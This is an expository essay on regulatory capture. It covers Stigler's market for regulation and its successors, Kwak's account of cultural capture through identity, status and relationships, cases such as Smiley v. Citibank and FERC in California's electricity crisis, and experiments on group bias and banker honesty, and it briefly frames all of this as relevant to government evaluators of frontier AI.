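# Cultural and cognitive capture of expert regulators, and the case of government AI evaluators

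## What regulatory capture means and where the theory came from

Regulatory capture is the idea that an agency meant to control an industry can end up serving it. The economists who made the idea famous explained it by self-interest. In their account, now called material capture, officials want a larger budget, political support or a well-paid job later on, and the industry can help with all of these. Since the 2008 financial crisis, some scholars have also described cultural capture, in which officials move toward the industry's view because of the people they know, admire and identify with, without anyone paying them. Governments now have a new reason to care which account is right, because some of them hire staff from frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test those labs' models.

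### A late fee in California

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian with two Citibank credit cards, sued the bank over its late fees. On one card, Citibank charged her $15 for each month she didn't make the minimum payment within 25 days of the due date. South Dakota, where Citibank based its credit card business, allowed such fees, but Smiley argued that California did not. The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a national bank charge its customers the "interest" that its home state permits, even if they live in another state, so the case depended on whether a late fee is interest.

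While the suit was moving through the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. It proposed the rule in March 1995 and adopted it in February 1996. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency* then cited the rule in support of Citibank. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia backed Smiley, while fourteen states and the American Bankers Association backed the bank. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Citibank in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the statute was ambiguous, that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (a doctrine the Court gave up in 2024), and that it did not matter if this lawsuit had prompted the rule.

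The rule's timing looks bad, and so does its place in a long OCC campaign to free national banks from state limits, which Kwak (2014) describes in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. When the agency proposed in 2003 to override more state law, it received over 2,700 comment letters. The great majority of the letters that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the OCC kept its core.

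There were also reasonable arguments for the OCC's rule. California's own supreme court had ruled for Citibank before the OCC adopted it, while New Jersey's had read the same statute the opposite way, so someone had to resolve the conflict. Kwak also grants that the policy had plausible merits, since a bank that must follow fifty sets of fee rules has higher costs, and a bank that cannot charge late payers may raise the interest rate for everyone.

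If the OCC's lawyers privately thought that a late fee was not interest and wrote the rule to please the banks, that would look like capture. It was honest judgement, right or wrong, if they would have written the same rule over the banks' objections. A more awkward possibility, between these two, is that they sincerely believed the rule was correct, partly because they had spent their working lives among bankers.

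### Stigler's market for regulation

People suspected this kind of influence long before there was a theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railroads. Olney predicted that as the commission got older, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". The political scientist Marver Bernstein quoted that letter in 1955, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, and described a life cycle. Public anger leads to the creation of a commission, which is zealous in its youth. Then the public and Congress lose interest, and only the industry stays involved. The commission settles into a comfortable maturity and finally an old age in which it mostly protects the firms it was meant to control. Bernstein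 said less about why politicians would tolerate this drift.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler proposed an explanation for capture. He treated regulation as a good like any other, with buyers and sellers, and argued that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and it works mainly for their benefit.

In Stigler's theory, industries seek regulation because the state can lawfully coerce and firms cannot. An industry can use that power to obtain a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. Stigler argued that firms prefer barriers to entry over cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it, whereas a barrier protects the firms already in the industry. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American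 consumers $5 billion or more a year, though the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive.

In this theory, politicians sell regulation in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign money. The theory has to explain why a democracy would agree to a trade in which the public loses more than the industry gains. Suppose a rule would raise the profits of five firms by $20 million each and cost 100 million consumers $2 each. The firms would gain $100 million and the public would lose $200 million, so informed voters would reject the rule if they could vote on it directly. But citizens vote only every few years, on many issues at once, and finding out what this one rule does would take an evening, which is worth more than $2 to almost anyone.

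Each firm, meanwhile, can spend $2 million on lobbying and campaign contributions and still clear $18 million. Consumers could match the firms' combined $10 million by giving ten cents each. But each consumer can see that one dime changes nothing and that they would benefit from a victory whether or not they gave, so most keep the dime. The economist Mancur Olson had analysed this "free rider" problem in 1965. The firms face the same temptation, but with only five of them, it is easy to see who has not paid. A legislator who blocks the rule therefore makes five well-funded enemies and wins hardly any votes. Refusing ten industries instead of one makes matters worse, because the voters who would benefit from all ten refusals still do not form a group.

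Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. Some of it is hard to explain any other way. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. His main statistical test compared truck weight limits across 48 states and found looser limits where railroads ran longer hauls and so were less threatened by trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese (2016), in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have long rail hauls and also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so regulators acting in the public interest could have produced the same pattern. Stigler himself called the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, not robust.

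### What his successors changed

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the argument into a calculation. The regulator wants the largest possible political majority,

M = n·f − (N − n)·h,

where n is the number of people who gain from a rule, N is everybody, f is the chance that a gainer gives support and h is the chance that a loser fights back. Each further dollar handed to the winners buys less support than the one before, and each further dollar taken from the losers provokes more opposition. So the regulator stops early. The five firms might like to take $5 from every consumer and get only $2, because beyond that point the rule would make enemies faster than friends. On this account no single interest takes everything, and some consumers may even end up on the winning side with a subsidised price.

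Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) models groups that compete for influence and accounts for the waste that political favours create. In the example, consumers lose $200 million but the firms gain only $100 million. The larger this gap, the less those who receive the favour press for it and the more those who pay for it press against it, so very wasteful favours are harder to keep.

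*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) separates the agency from the legislature, which Stigler had treated as one. In the model, a firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress does not, so it relies on an agency that sometimes finds out. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing. If costs are in fact low, that claim is worth money to the firm, because Congress will go on paying as though they might be high. The firm can share the gain with the agency through a bribe or, more often, a future job. Congress's best defence is to let the firm keep less of the profit from low costs, which makes the agency's silence less valuable but also gives the firm less reason to cut costs. A captured agency in this model leaves findings out of its reports, and an outsider without its expertise will have trouble noticing the omission.

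The largest gap in Stigler's account concerns where regulation comes from. If industries seek regulation for their own benefit, it is hard to explain why they fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s. Peltzman concedes the point in an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, and recalls an episode from his time as a White House staff economist in 1970–71. A committee was preparing to open trucking and railroads to competition when Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, summoned its members and explained that most of the 435 representatives had truckers and a Teamsters union local in their districts. That ended the plan. As president, Ford relaunched the same reforms in 1975, and Congress passed all of them within five years. The truckers' lobby had been powerful for the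 reasons Stigler gave, but it still lost once inflation and railroad bankruptcies had made the old system too expensive to defend. Peltzman's revised view is that industries often resist a new regulator but, once it exists, have a large influence on how it behaves.

### Proving it

By the time of the financial crisis, commentators were alleging capture almost everywhere, usually citing a bad outcome and a suspicious friendship. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a definition meant to restrain such claims. Regulation is captured when an industry, by "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs it, in law or in application, away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore define the public interest specifically enough that a critic could prove the account wrong. They must also show that policy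 shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, that the industry sought the shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Nobody has shown that *Smiley* meets this test. Cheap credit and protection from fees are both reasonable accounts of the public interest, but they support opposite policies. A Comptroller's letter of 1964 had said that late charges were not properly interest, which might suggest a later shift, but the Supreme Court thought the letter too informal to count as policy. The bankers' only visible action was filing a brief, which is ordinary open argument.

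Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace both it and the agency. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they give the example of a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40, for a net benefit of 60. If capture destroys 20 of that value, the public is still 40 ahead and the capture is weak. If it destroys 70, the public is 10 behind and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. The distinction matters for remedies because Stigler's followers tended to move straight from diagnosing capture to recommending deregulation, which may be exactly what an industry wants. Carpenter and Moss use the term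 "corrosive capture" for cases where firms use their influence to weaken rules or enforcement, and they think this is the more common form today.

By itself, a decision that favours industry is weak evidence of capture, partly because every decision favours somebody. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which kept out rivals of the existing stations, and historians long treated this as textbook capture. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer look at the record revealed no improper pressure from broadcasters, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Technical complexity can also make a regulator look captured. A regulator who needs specialised information from firms may have to accept terms that suit them, and those terms may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. Reiss (2014) objects to the word "capture"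 itself, arguing that using it prejudges close relations between agency and industry as bad and hides what the public gains from them.

The requirement of intent is a particular problem for cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms set out to produce it for their own benefit. Yet an official can adopt an industry's aims and its picture of reality, a condition often called cognitive capture, without anyone planning it, and the public would be served no better than if someone had. It seems sensible to keep the strict test for accusing an industry and use a looser one for deciding whether an agency's judgement needs protecting.

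### The revolving door and three kinds of work

Much of the argument about capture concerns the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulator and industry. People who join the agency from industry bring expertise, along with any loyalties and habits of thought they picked up there. Officials who leave for industry raise the older worry about self-interest. Laffont and Tirole quote a former assistant secretary of defense who warned that an officer who controls a contractor too firmly may be spoiling his chance of a second career. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm might prefer offering such jobs to paying bribes, which are secret. When a firm publicly hires a lenient official, other officials can see that it rewards leniency.

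The signs of capture would depend on the regulator's work. Officials who write rules, as the OCC did in *Smiley*, leave a trail of drafts and comment letters, and opponents can challenge the result in court. Supervisors monitor particular firms, mostly in private, and they tend to fail by not acting. Kwak's examples include the Federal Reserve's decision not to examine certain mortgage lenders for breaches of consumer protection law. Evaluators judge a product, as the Food and Drug Administration does with a new medicine. They often depend on the maker for data and access, and they must decide how much evidence of safety is enough. An advantage for big companies does not prove that evaluators are captured, because in Carpenter's models of product approval large firms can do better even under an uncaptured regulator. A government AI evaluator, who tests frontier models for dangerous abilities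 and weak safeguards, also judges products, but has far fewer precedents than a drug reviewer for what should count as a pass.

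## How regulators could come to think like the industry

In August 2008, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, the economist Willem Buiter attributed the Fed's response to the growing market panic partly to "cognitive regulatory capture". He suggested that officials can absorb the aims, interests and picture of reality of the firms they oversee "as if by osmosis". In 2010 Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used the phrase "cognitive capture" for a tendency he saw in financial regulators to solve problems together with a bank when they could have enforced existing rules. Kwak quotes both men, and his own theory is largely an attempt to explain how regulators might absorb an industry's views in this way.

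In *13 Bankers* (2010), James Kwak and the economist Simon Johnson argued that the belief that unfettered finance is always good for society had become a kind of "cultural capital", an idea that people adopt partly because it confers prestige. Kwak later told ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that people in Washington were very impressed by the rich, powerful and clever people from Wall Street and assumed that what these people said must be true.

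*Turning a Blind Eye* (Wilmarth, 2013) lists some of the beliefs that spread this way. Much of Washington thought that giant banks were safer than smaller, specialised ones, that multinational companies needed them, and that stricter rules would drive business abroad and make credit scarcer at home. Wilmarth thinks there was abundant evidence against all of these beliefs. He also attributes Wall Street's influence to lobbying, campaign money and competition between regulators.

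Kwak calls the process cultural capture, and he thinks it works through shared, unstated understandings. It is only one route to cognitive capture, which could also happen to an official who read only what the industry sent her.

### Identity, status and relationships

The first of the three mechanisms Kwak describes is identity. People trust members of their own group more than outsiders and treat them better. Laboratory studies find this even when an experimenter has just made up the groups. People also like to act as they think a member of their group should. Everyone belongs to several groups, and their behaviour depends on which one is foremost in their mind.

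A regulator might feel closer to bankers than to consumer advocates and so put more trust in the bankers' facts. Her view of her own role also matters. She will be more receptive to the argument in *Smiley* that treating late fees as interest lowers the cost of credit if she sees herself as a steward of efficient markets than if she sees herself as a defender of the little guy. In both cases she wants ordinary people to be better off.

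In 2010, staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive who had flown in for the meeting introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and then named the bank regulator they worked for. Regulators keep staff on site at the largest banks, which probably made the slip more likely. Kwak adds that before the Bureau existed, none of the four main federal bank regulators had consumer protection as its primary task, so people rarely joined them to do that work. He contrasts them with the Environmental Protection Agency, where applicants tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

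Regulators can be influenced by identifying with the people they regulate, even without admiring them or being their friends. For example, a former small-town loan officer who now examines rural banks might never have met a bank's managers, and they might earn less than she does. But if they give an excuse for a bad loan that she used to give, she might accept it sooner than another examiner would.

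Deferring to people who know more is sensible, but people also defer to those with high status on subjects where that status is no evidence of knowledge. Kwak cites an anthropological example of a society in which great turtle hunters are listened to more on public affairs than anyone else. Experimenters have produced similar deference by assigning ranks at random. This may be partly because we treat a high-status person's behaviour as a kind of command. We may also share a prestigious group's opinions because it is an easy way to claim some of the group's status.

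Before the crisis, finance had nearly every kind of status. It had money, glamour (at one point it hired 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work), and winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. Kwak's regulatory example is value-at-risk, a statistical estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use value-at-risk models to calculate their capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The models had little practical testing, but famous economists supported them.

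Kwak allows that academic endorsement may be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct, so a regulator who could not follow the mathematics was not obviously foolish to choose the models. But he worries that believing in the latest theory also made people feel sophisticated, which is no evidence that the theory is correct. That feeling could affect even an official who has never met a banker and feels no kinship with bankers. For example, she might read a laureate's paper, not quite follow it, and be embarrassed to say that she doubts it.

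Relationships are the most familiar influence. In November 2009 the finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a briefing at the U.S. Treasury and came away more sympathetic to the officials. "I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote. Kwak attended a similar briefing a few months later and notes that the only material benefit was cookies. People want the good opinion of those they will meet again, and this pressure grows when they meet more often and when the other person can see more of what they do. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her work, unless their shifts hardly overlapped.

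In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave a mundane version of the same idea: regulators cooperate with firms because they want a working life without conflict. This pressure could in principle favour consumer groups just as much, but in practice it is the industry that keeps meeting with regulators. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, estimated that more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Hundreds of progressive organisations had formed a coalition to press for reform while Congress was debating it, but they could not match the banks' presence once the work moved to the agencies. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, and it is worse when someone has to visit an agency every month for years.

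Kwak's example shows how relationships can influence a regulator without the other two mechanisms. An official may identify strongly as a civil servant and oppose everything a bank's lawyer stands for, but their children go to the same school. He can find it unpleasant to be harsh with her at work when he will see her at the weekend, even if he neither agrees with her nor looks up to her.

### Where it should be strongest

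Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators closely resemble the industry's representatives, the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, the two sides have many social ties, and the issues are so technical that it is hard to tell who gains from each option. Finance before 2008 meets all these conditions, but this is weak support for the list because Kwak drew it up with finance in mind.

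Other industries would be a better test. In the interview with ProMarket, Kwak named technology as a likely case, because people see it as the future and few can judge it for themselves. He named coal mining as an unlikely one. He added that technology companies often face a powerful opponent, as when telecom companies fought them over net neutrality. Subprime lending met no such opposition in the early 2000s, partly because its visible effect was to extend home ownership, which the Clinton and Bush administrations both strongly supported.

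If bribes were legal, they would be the simplest and surest way to capture a regulator, and Kwak expects cultural influence to become more important as the law closes off bribes and similar inducements. Material and cultural capture can also work together. Suppose an official hopes for a job at a bank but believes that banks harm their customers. Siding with the banks would make her uneasy. If she comes to believe that free markets are good for everyone, she can help the banks and her own career with a clear conscience. So an official who later takes an industry job may have been sincere, though the prospect of the job may still have influenced her.

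Kwak calls cultural capture a side effect of the way business is done, though he expects firms to exploit it if they notice that it works. When he worked in business himself, he and his colleagues looked for as many social connections as they could before calling on a big company. AT&T made a more visible effort in December 2010, when it sent the Federal Communications Commission 1,530 cupcakes while the agency was writing rules for internet traffic. The cupcakes might count as "intent and action" under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but a friendship between two parents at a school would not.

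### What complexity adds

Technical difficulty strengthens all three mechanisms. When an official can't check a claim herself, she has to judge it by other means, and the easiest are whether the speaker seems to be her kind of person, whether the speaker is eminent, and whether she knows and likes them. Before the financial crisis, regulators repeatedly faced claims that were hard to check, because new products such as complex derivatives fell outside both existing statutes and the agencies' past decisions.

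Complexity can also favour the industry when officials are perfectly rational and have no friends there. McCarty (2017), in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, models a legislature that must decide whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm has a reason to put less effort into regulating itself, because the agency may use the results against it.

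In a hypothetical example, a bank could spend $2 million on a system that identifies its dangerous loans and would save it $5 million. If the regulator sees things much as the bank does, it would use the results only to ban loans that the bank would drop anyway. The bank would come out $3 million ahead, so it would build the system. A stricter regulator would use the same results to impose new requirements that cost the bank $4 million. The bank would then lose $1 million overall, so it wouldn't build the system, and the regulator would learn nothing. The stricter regulator could promise to be lenient, but the bank would have no reason to believe it would keep that promise once the results existed.

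McCarty's main result is that outcomes move closer to what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex. In the model, a legislature also has a legitimate reason to choose officials whose preferences are fairly close to the industry's, because the industry will share more information with them. Such an agency might look culturally captured to an outsider, even though no one had charmed or flattered its officials. Weber (2012) calls this kind of dependence on the industry's information "complexity capture" in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*.

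In *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), McCarty describes a debate between people who wanted to break up the big banks, people who wanted the government to leave the industry's structure alone, and a middle group who wanted to keep the structure but give regulators more capacity and power. The middle group mostly won in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. Their approach relies on agencies developing their own expertise, which McCarty's later model assumes they will find very hard.

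*Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents another model in which influence brings information, but it suggests recruiting a different kind of official. An interest group can put its effort into pure favour-seeking or into work that both wins the official over and reduces uncertainty about the policy. The second kind is worthwhile to the group because it might win her over, so a government whose officials were immune to influence would get less information. The best official in this model can be swayed by informative lobbying but starts out more opposed to the group than the government is. In McCarty's model, the firm hides information from a sceptical regulator because it fears how she will use it, whereas here the group produces information in the hope of changing her mind. Which model fits better probably depends on whether the regulator can act on a finding as soon as she has it or the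 firm still has time to argue.

### Five reasons for one opinion

Cultural capture is easy to confuse with other ways of arriving at an opinion that suits the industry. A bank supervisor in 2004, for example, may have had other reasons to favour letting large banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

She may have read the arguments for and against the models and honestly found the case for them stronger. If so, the same memo would have convinced her even if it had come from a consumer group, and a run of bad forecasts would change her mind. Lobbying that persuades in this way is how regulation ought to work, even if she turns out to be wrong.

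A regulator may have come to the agency already believing that governments should leave markets alone. Her dealings with bankers did not cause this ideological belief. Kwak points out that from Ronald Reagan onwards, deregulatory presidents appointed officials who had favoured looser rules long before they arrived in Washington. Better evidence might not change such a regulator's mind much, and neither would moving her to an agency with no bankers in it.

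The supervisor might also be swamped. Agencies have a legal duty to consider everything that people submit, and interest groups can exploit it by sending so much complicated material that officials can't digest it and fall back on shortcuts. The law professor Wendy Wagner named this tactic "information capture". Our supervisor may not like or admire the banks at all, and she might have reached the opposite conclusion with fewer pages to read and more staff.

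Groupthink would not require any bankers to be present. A regulator might keep her doubts about the models to herself because everyone in her office supports them and she doesn't want to be difficult. Kwak accepts that some people would call the mood of 2000–2007 groupthink, and one episode seems to fit that explanation better than deference to status. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, warned the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and Fed policy did not change. Rajan had ample academic prestige, so prestige alone can't have decided which ideas were accepted. It seems to have helped mainly ideas that the group already liked.

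In cultural capture, the supervisor has seen the same evidence as a sceptical colleague but gives the bank's models the benefit of the doubt because people she identifies with, looks up to or knows well have vouched for them. She would have been harder on an equally good memo from a stranger at a consumer group. This difference in treatment seems to be the most useful way to tell cultural capture from honest persuasion, but it is suspicious only when it exceeds any difference in how likely the two sources are to be right. If the bank's analyst knows more about the models, it is reasonable to give the analyst's memo more weight.

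Deep capture, a term from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon (2003), applies to society as a whole. They argue that powerful interests can shape the assumptions of judges, scholars and voters as well as regulators. Industry influence may therefore have shaped a regulator's ideology years before she applied for the job. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li 2023) similarly links capture to theories of power, drawing on an ethnographic study of digital trade rules. Deep capture is harder to test than capture within one agency, because if everyone has absorbed the same assumptions, researchers have nobody to compare the regulators with.

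Real officials will usually have several of these reasons at once. Kwak's fairly modest claim is that identity, status and relationships make beliefs that already have a plausible justification easier to adopt and harder to give up.

### The problem of proof

Because the theory's claims are modest, they are believable but also very hard to confirm. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always several explanations for a person's beliefs. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act exempted "qualified mortgages" from some requirements, and after heavy lobbying the definition became so broad that, by Kwak's estimate, it covered something like 95 percent of mortgages. Kwak told ProMarket that he thinks lobbyists weakened the statute, but he would not say whether culture had anything to do with it.

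People may also allege capture simply because a regulator decided against them. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, used data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration and found that those who failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. Cultural capture is an especially convenient charge because regulators can't refute it by showing that they took no money. Carpenter and Moss compare weak evidence of capture to a quarrel that neighbours overheard between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The quarrel is a good reason to question the son but not to convict him, and a supervisor's friendships with bankers deserve about the same weight as evidence of capture.

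Kwak replies that cultural capture can be real and important even if nobody can isolate it in a given case. If governments guard only against material self-interest, they will protect regulators from bribery but leave them open to every other influence that a motivated industry can use. He accepts that it may be right to limit bribes and worry about nothing else, but says we ought to reach that conclusion deliberately rather than by default. This is a good argument for taking cultural capture seriously, and it would justify precautions with few drawbacks. However, it does not establish how large the effect is, which a government would want to know before turning away experienced recruits or keeping its staff at a distance from the firms.

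The size of the effect is easier to study across many decisions than in one. Suppose an agency assigned supervisors to banks by lottery, so that those who already sympathised with a bank could not seek a posting there. If cultural capture is common, supervisors assigned to banks where former colleagues work should be more lenient than the rest, even if they are about to retire and have no interest in a bank job. Their leniency should grow with time on site, fade after a transfer and be greatest on technical questions. Supervisors should also judge the same submission more favourably when it carries a prestigious bank's letterhead than when it carries no name.

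Other results would count against the theory. Leniency might vary only with an official's chances of getting an industry job, as material capture predicts. Officials' views might not change after years of contact with the industry. Former bankers might even be stricter than other supervisors because they know where banks hide problems.

### Who captured California's regulator

A study that looked only at present contacts could blame the wrong people. Under Kwak's mechanisms, regulators would side with people close to them, but they often deal with several groups of stakeholders with much the same background and standing. Rilinger (2021), in *Who captures whom?*, argues that the theory then can't predict whose view will win. He suggests first identifying what the regulator misunderstood, then tracing when and from whom the misunderstanding came.

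His case is California's electricity crisis. In 1998 the state opened competitive wholesale markets for power. Its three big utilities sold most of their generating plants and had to buy electricity from producers such as Duke and traders such as Enron. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had to make sure that no seller had enough market power to push prices above the competitive level. From April 2000, sellers could push prices above that level by holding back supply. Economists later attributed at least 59 percent of that summer's price increases to market power. Until early 2001, FERC blamed the increases on genuine shortages, as Enron did.

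Rilinger rules out material capture of FERC, although many people concluded that Enron had bought the agency. Enron had recommended several of FERC's chairs and had privileged access to the commissioners, but several investigations found no evidence that anyone at FERC had received favours for adopting Enron's view. FERC had also imposed price caps that the sellers opposed, and the commissioners were risking their own careers by letting the crisis continue. Rilinger therefore turns to the commissioners' beliefs.

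FERC had good evidence of market power in California long before 2001. In August and October 1998 a committee monitoring the California markets sent it two reports, with data, that traced sudden price spikes to market power. Someone from a local monitoring unit also went to Washington at least twice to explain the problem to the commissioners. Yet the usual story is that Enron and the other sellers dazzled FERC or kept the evidence from it. Rilinger calls this an "information problem", in which regulators would recognise the misconduct if they saw the evidence. There were signs of such a problem in 2001, when FERC told sellers to justify any price above a certain level. The traders sent it thousands of pages of transaction records every day, and the staff did not try to review them, which is a very clear case of what Wagner calls information capture.

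The commissioners had the evidence but failed to see what it meant, which Rilinger calls a "worldview problem". FERC thought of electricity markets as physical marketplaces. Electricity spreads across the whole network, but a legal doctrine reflecting this view, the "contract path", treated it as though it travelled along the route named in a contract. Electricity is also hard to store, and customers can't quickly do without it, so when supply is tight even a fairly small seller can raise the price by holding some back. FERC's measure of market power did not account for this. The flaw was in FERC's framing, its shared view of which risks matter and what counts as evidence.

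FERC had adopted the contract path from the utilities in the 1980s. The utilities were the buyers in California's new markets, and the high prices of the crisis drove some of them into bankruptcy. According to Rilinger, the idea they had given FERC kept it from helping them. A mistaken worldview can last this long because officials who hold it read the warning signs as harmless and so have little reason to revise it.

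Calling this "capture" arguably stretches the word too far. The case fails Carpenter and Moss's test because the utilities can't have intended to ruin themselves, and "an old mistake that came from the industry" might describe it just as well. Rilinger's point about timing holds either way. Someone who counted FERC's meetings and phone calls in 2000 would have found plenty of contact with Enron but nothing to show where the contract path came from.

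## What experiments show about identity, status and judgement

Experimenters can decide at random who belongs to which group, who has high status or who has a client. If the people they treat differently then behave differently, by more than chance would explain, the treatment must be the cause. The California electricity crisis can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun it with commissioners who had never dealt with a utility. But most participants in the experiments are dividing small sums of money in a laboratory, which is very different from deciding whether a bank is safe.

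### Invented groups and random stars

Psychologists have long created groups based on trivial preferences, such as which of two sets of paintings people like more. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, used such groups to measure how people treat insiders and outsiders when money is at stake. Participants paired with someone from their own group rather than the other group showed 47 percent more charity when they were better off than their partner and 93 percent less envy when they were worse off. They were also 19 percent more likely to reward a member of their own group for behaving well and 13 percent less likely to punish one for behaving badly.

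Punishing bad behaviour is the closest of these to a supervisor's job. For every 100 strangers an inspector with the same bias would fine for a breach, she would fine 87 members of her own group. That difference isn't huge, but it appeared in a group whose members had no shared past and would have no shared future.

Real groups can have the same effect. In a study by Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier, which Kwak cites, Swiss officer trainees were more trusting and more trustworthy toward members of their own platoon than toward members of other platoons. The army had assigned trainees to platoons at random, so platoon-mates had no more in common at the start than any other trainees.

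People vary a lot around these averages. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) distinguishes "groupy" people, who favour their own group, from people who don't. It reports that groupy people were more common in the American counties where manufacturing's share of jobs had fallen most. So two regulators with the same career and friends might differ in how much those friends influence them.

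Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel tested the effect of status by giving people a trivia quiz and naming some of them "stars". Participants thought the stars had earned the title, but the choice was effectively random. Participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Stars received higher offers. Kwak points out that people might have offered stars more because they expected good quiz players to reject low offers. But in later market experiments, high-status players still did better when everyone could see that their status was random.

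Giving a star more money is different from believing what the star says. An experiment by Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund comes a little closer to testing belief. Low-status participants tended to copy high-status participants who donated first, while high-status participants were less likely to copy low-status ones. But copying a donation is a much smaller step than accepting a bank's risk model because a Nobel laureate approves of it.

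### Auditors with an imaginary client

Auditors make judgements for a living, so they are a better comparison for regulators. In 2006 Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that auditors who favour a client are seldom knowingly corrupt. They described a process of "moral seduction", in which an auditor makes a series of small, defensible judgements in the client's favour without noticing where they lead.

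An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another firm that did business with the company. The first group was on average about 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. These auditors had never met the client and would never receive a fee from it, so imagining that it had hired them seems to have been enough to affect their judgement. A regulator officially has no client, so the result would apply to her only if she had started to think of herself as working for the bank.

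### Bankers and regulators tossing coins

Kwak's theory assumes that people act according to whichever of their identities is foremost in their mind. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested this idea on 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned 61 to answer seven questions about their work and the other 67 to answer questions on other subjects, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss paid about $20, provided the person's total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but an honest group should report about 50 percent wins.

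The employees who had answered the neutral questions reported winning 51.6 percent of the time, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2 percent of the time, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26 percent of them had cheated. Questions about work had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries, and questions about banking had none on 222 students. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty.

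Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, thinks the result is noise. According to the supplement, the people from other industries reported 59.8 percent wins when nobody had mentioned their work, and the students reported 57.9 percent. The bankers who had answered the neutral questions were therefore the only honest group in the study. One could just as easily conclude that bankers are unusually honest off duty, though Collins does not believe that interpretation either.

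Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran nearly the same test on commercial bankers in two other regions. They also tested people outside banking, including two samples of staff at financial regulators. The table gives the average number of wins out of ten that each group reported.

| Sample | People | Neutral questions | Questions about work |
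|---|---|---|---|
| Bank employees (Cohn and colleagues) | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 |
| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| Bankers, Middle East | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 5.26 | 5.22 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. The Asia Pacific sample was large enough to give a margin of error of about 0.27 wins, so an effect as big as the original 0.66 is very unlikely there. The Middle East sample of bankers was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

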